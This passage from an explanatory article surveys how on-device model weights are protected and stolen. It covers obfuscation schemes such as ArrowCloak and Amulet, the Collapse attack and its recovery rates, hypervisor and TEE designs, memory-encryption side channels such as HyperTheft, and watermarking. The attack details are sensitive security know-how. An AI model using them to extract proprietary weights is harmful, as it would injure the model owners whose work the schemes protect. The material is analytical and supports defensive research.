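The attack needs the exact public model the company started from. When the researchers gave it a separately trained GPT-2, it matched only 0.09% of the columns, and the copy did little better than guessing. An attacker can tell which public model is right because the correct one gives much clearer matches. But the attack wouldn't work on a model that a company trained from scratch and never published.

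ArrowCloak's designers had argued that recovering the weights was as hard as Learning with Errors, a problem about noisy equations that underlies much modern cryptography. To show this, they needed to prove that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve that problem, but they had instead rewritten ArrowCloak to resemble it. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues found other errors, including a rounding step that multiplies the two sides of an equation by different factors.

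Using more secret directions makes the copy worse, but each direction adds to the TEE's work. For BERT, where a column can point in at most 768 independent directions, the results were:

| Secret directions | Columns matched | Copy gives the original's answer | TEE arithmetic, compared with no GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
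| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

The task has two possible answers, so 48% is no better than guessing. At that point, removing the mask takes as much arithmetic as doing all the protected multiplications in the TEE, so using the GPU no longer saves any arithmetic. The percentages count operations, not running time, which also depends on the hardware.

### How far cheap disguises can go

A broader analysis from September 2026 suggests that the problem isn't specific to ArrowCloak. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* shows that seven published schemes use only four kinds of change to the weights, and that any efficient combination of these has the form

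W̃ = (W + S + L) D Π

S changes a few individual weights, and L is a mask with few directions, like ArrowCloak's. None of the four freely mixes private columns with one another, so most of each column's direction survives.

Collapse, the paper's attack on such disguises, uses several versions of the same layer, each disguised differently. Many schemes choose new secrets every few rounds to stop attackers from collecting information about the old ones. But each new mask covers different directions, so an attacker can learn from one version what is hidden in another, and changing secrets more often can make a lightweight scheme less safe. Collapse combines four versions, matches the result to the public model, and then trains the copy on up to 1% of the original amount of task data.

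The table gives the copies' average accuracy over ten combinations of models and tasks. The models were BERT, an image classifier and two Qwen language models with up to 1.5 billion weights.

| Scheme | Secret change | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | A few individual weights | 90.54% |
| LoRO | Mask with few directions | 90.63% |
| TSQP | Scaling | 90.53% |
| TransLinkGuard | Reordering | 90.59% |
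| ArrowCloak | Mask, scaling and reordering | 90.33% |
| All four changes together | | 89.97% |

An attacker with the original weights would reach 91.11%, while an attacker with only the public model and the same task data would reach 62.51%. Disguising the weights therefore gave almost no protection. But these tests cover only the changes to the weights, and some of the published systems have other safeguards.

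The extended scheme, O_ext, mixes columns in pairs and rows in pairs. In the researchers' prototype, it took 903 milliseconds for one BERT block, compared with 923 for ArrowCloak. In both cases, the GPU's calculation took less than 1% of the time, and most of the rest was spent moving data and removing the disguise.

Collapse gained nothing on average from the weights that O_ext exposed, but the results varied. For the smaller Qwen model on film reviews, the copy reached 66.94%, nearly 16 points more than an attacker achieved without the exposed weights. The researchers also didn't adapt Collapse to O_ext.

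### Amulet's stronger mask

Amulet uses dense random masks, which mix all the columns and all the rows, and still avoids most of the cost. Mao and colleagues choose the masks so that those of neighbouring layers cancel out. For the first layer, the disguised input and weights are

X̃ = P X Q₀

W̃₁ = Q₀⁻¹ W₁ Q₁

P, Q₀ and Q₁ are secret random matrices, and Q₀⁻¹ is the inverse of Q₀. When the GPU multiplies the disguised input by the disguised weights, Q₀ and Q₀⁻¹ cancel, leaving P X W₁ Q₁. The next layer's weights begin with Q₁⁻¹, which cancels Q₁ in the same way. The TEE therefore only has to disguise the first input and restore the last output, whereas ArrowCloak and similar schemes return to the TEE at every layer.

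The ReLU makes this harder. For the readings (1, 0), the small network's ReLU turns −1.3 and 0.723 into 0 and 0.723, whose sum and difference are both 0.723. If a mask had replaced the original two values with their sum, −0.577, and their difference, 2.023, the ReLU would instead give 0 and 2.023.

Amulet solves this problem by temporarily replacing the mixture with individual values in a random order, each multiplied by random positive numbers. A ReLU works correctly on those values because multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign, and the GPU then restores the mixture. These steps need several extra matrices for every ReLU, and a ResNet-50 grew from 90 to 266 megabytes.

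On a laptop with an RTX 2070 Super graphics card, Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as the unprotected models. It was 8 to 9 times faster than running everything in the TEE, and 2 to 3 times faster than TEESlice and TSQP. Amulet did not change the models' classifications.

These times don't include preparing fresh masks for each input, which took 5 to 8 milliseconds for three image classifiers and about 0.7 seconds for BERT and the smallest GPT-2. A device can prepare masks while idle, but many requests in a row could use them up.

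The researchers claim to prove that the exposed weights contain no information about the originals, even for an attacker with unlimited computing power. The proof assumes that the TEE leaks nothing and that the masks come uniformly from all invertible matrices. In the described design, however, each number in a mask comes from the range −1 to 1. Doubling a layer's weights then doubles the exposed numbers, so their size reveals something about the original weights.

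An attacker can learn more by combining layers. In a transformer's attention block, two of the exposed matrices are N⁻¹ W_v S and S⁻¹ W_o N, where W_v and W_o are private weights and N and S are masks. Multiplying them cancels S and leaves N⁻¹ (W_v W_o) N. The diagonal of this matrix has the same sum as the diagonal of W_v W_o, whatever N is. For example, if W_v W_o has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and N has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the attacker gets a matrix with the rows (−2, −4) and (3, 7). Both diagonals add up to 5.

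This contradicts the claim that nothing leaks when layers are combined, although such a sum reveals far less than the weights themselves. Mao and colleagues also found that masking greatly changed the statistical distribution of the weights. That is weak evidence, because comparing distributions can miss a relation between columns, which was ArrowCloak's weak point. A better test would give the attacker the public pretrained model and all the exposed layers together.

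### Bringing the accelerator inside

A device that can protect its accelerator doesn't have to expose any weights, even disguised ones. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe StrongBox (2022), which extends TrustZone to the GPUs of Arm devices and marks selected parts of GPU memory as secure.

ASGARD, which Moon, Kim and colleagues presented in 2025, uses virtualisation instead. A hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath the operating system, controls which memory each part of the device can reach. It puts the whole model into a protected virtual machine with direct access to the chip's neural accelerator. Android runs alongside it but can't read the weights. The researchers built ASGARD on a Rockchip RK3588S, an ordinary Android chip, without changing the manufacturer's closed software, and report a negligible slowdown.

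Public pretrained models don't help an attacker here, because there is nothing to compare them with. The design's security depends instead on the hypervisor, which must have no exploitable flaws and must be able to stop the accelerator from reaching other memory. An app developer can't install a hypervisor on a customer's phone, so the manufacturer has to provide it. The test on one chip shows that existing hardware can support the design, but other chips may not isolate their accelerators as well.

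### What leaks from trusted hardware

All of these designs assume that data inside the TEE stays secret. The analyses of ArrowCloak and the other disguises exclude side channels, and Mao and colleagues leave them to separate defences, such as randomising how the program uses memory.

Some TEEs encrypt memory in a way that creates a side channel. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, methods that scale to terabytes of protected memory encrypt identical data identically. An attacker who can't read a value can still see when it repeats. In the small network, for example, the ReLU often writes a zero to the same place, and the repeated encrypted value could show which inputs switched that part of the network off.

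*HyperTheft* (2024) used encrypted memory this way to steal the weights of networks inside TEEs, and *CipherSteal* (2025) used it to steal their inputs. TEE.Fail exploits the same property with a device placed between the processor and its memory.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that a trusted execution environment (TEE) is not designed to be secure against someone with physical access. A cloud company can lock its server room, but a phone's owner has physical access and is the person the developer wants to hide the model from. The low overhead of GPU TEEs in data centres is therefore poor evidence of how well a TEE would protect a model on a customer's device.

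Disguises that take little computation also make a small leak more damaging. A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has 589,824 weights, but ArrowCloak disguises it with only 3,072 secret numbers: 768 scales, 768 multiples, the 768 numbers in v and the order of the 768 columns. An attacker who obtained these secrets through a side channel could restore the whole layer exactly, without a public model.

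### Proving theft with a watermark

Huang and colleagues list watermarking among the main defences for models on phones, alongside obfuscation, authorisation and trusted execution environments (TEEs). A watermark can help the owner show that a suspicious model is a copy, but it doesn't stop anyone from extracting the model.

In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018), Adi and colleagues trained a network to give secret, wrong labels to a set of unusual pictures. Suppose an owner has 20 such pictures and the network has ten classes. An unrelated network that guessed at random would match about two of the secret labels. It would have less than a one in a quadrillion chance of matching at least 18, so that many matches would be strong evidence of copying. To run the test, the owner only needs to send the pictures to the suspected model, even if it runs on someone else's server.

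Other watermarks are in the weights. Uchida and colleagues (2017) trained a network so that the signs of certain weighted sums of its weights encode a secret message. To read the message, the owner needs the suspect model's weights in the right order. Folding, quantisation or a disguise such as ArrowCloak's could make that difficult, so an owner should check that the watermark survives in the file that ships.

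A thief can also try to remove a watermark by training the model further, deleting some of its weights, or training a new network on its outputs. Lukas and colleagues (2022) tested watermarks for image classifiers against many such attacks and found that none of the schemes they surveyed was robust in practice. A watermark that survives is useful only if the owner can find and test the copy. If every customer receives the same watermark, a match shows that someone copied the model but not which customer leaked it.
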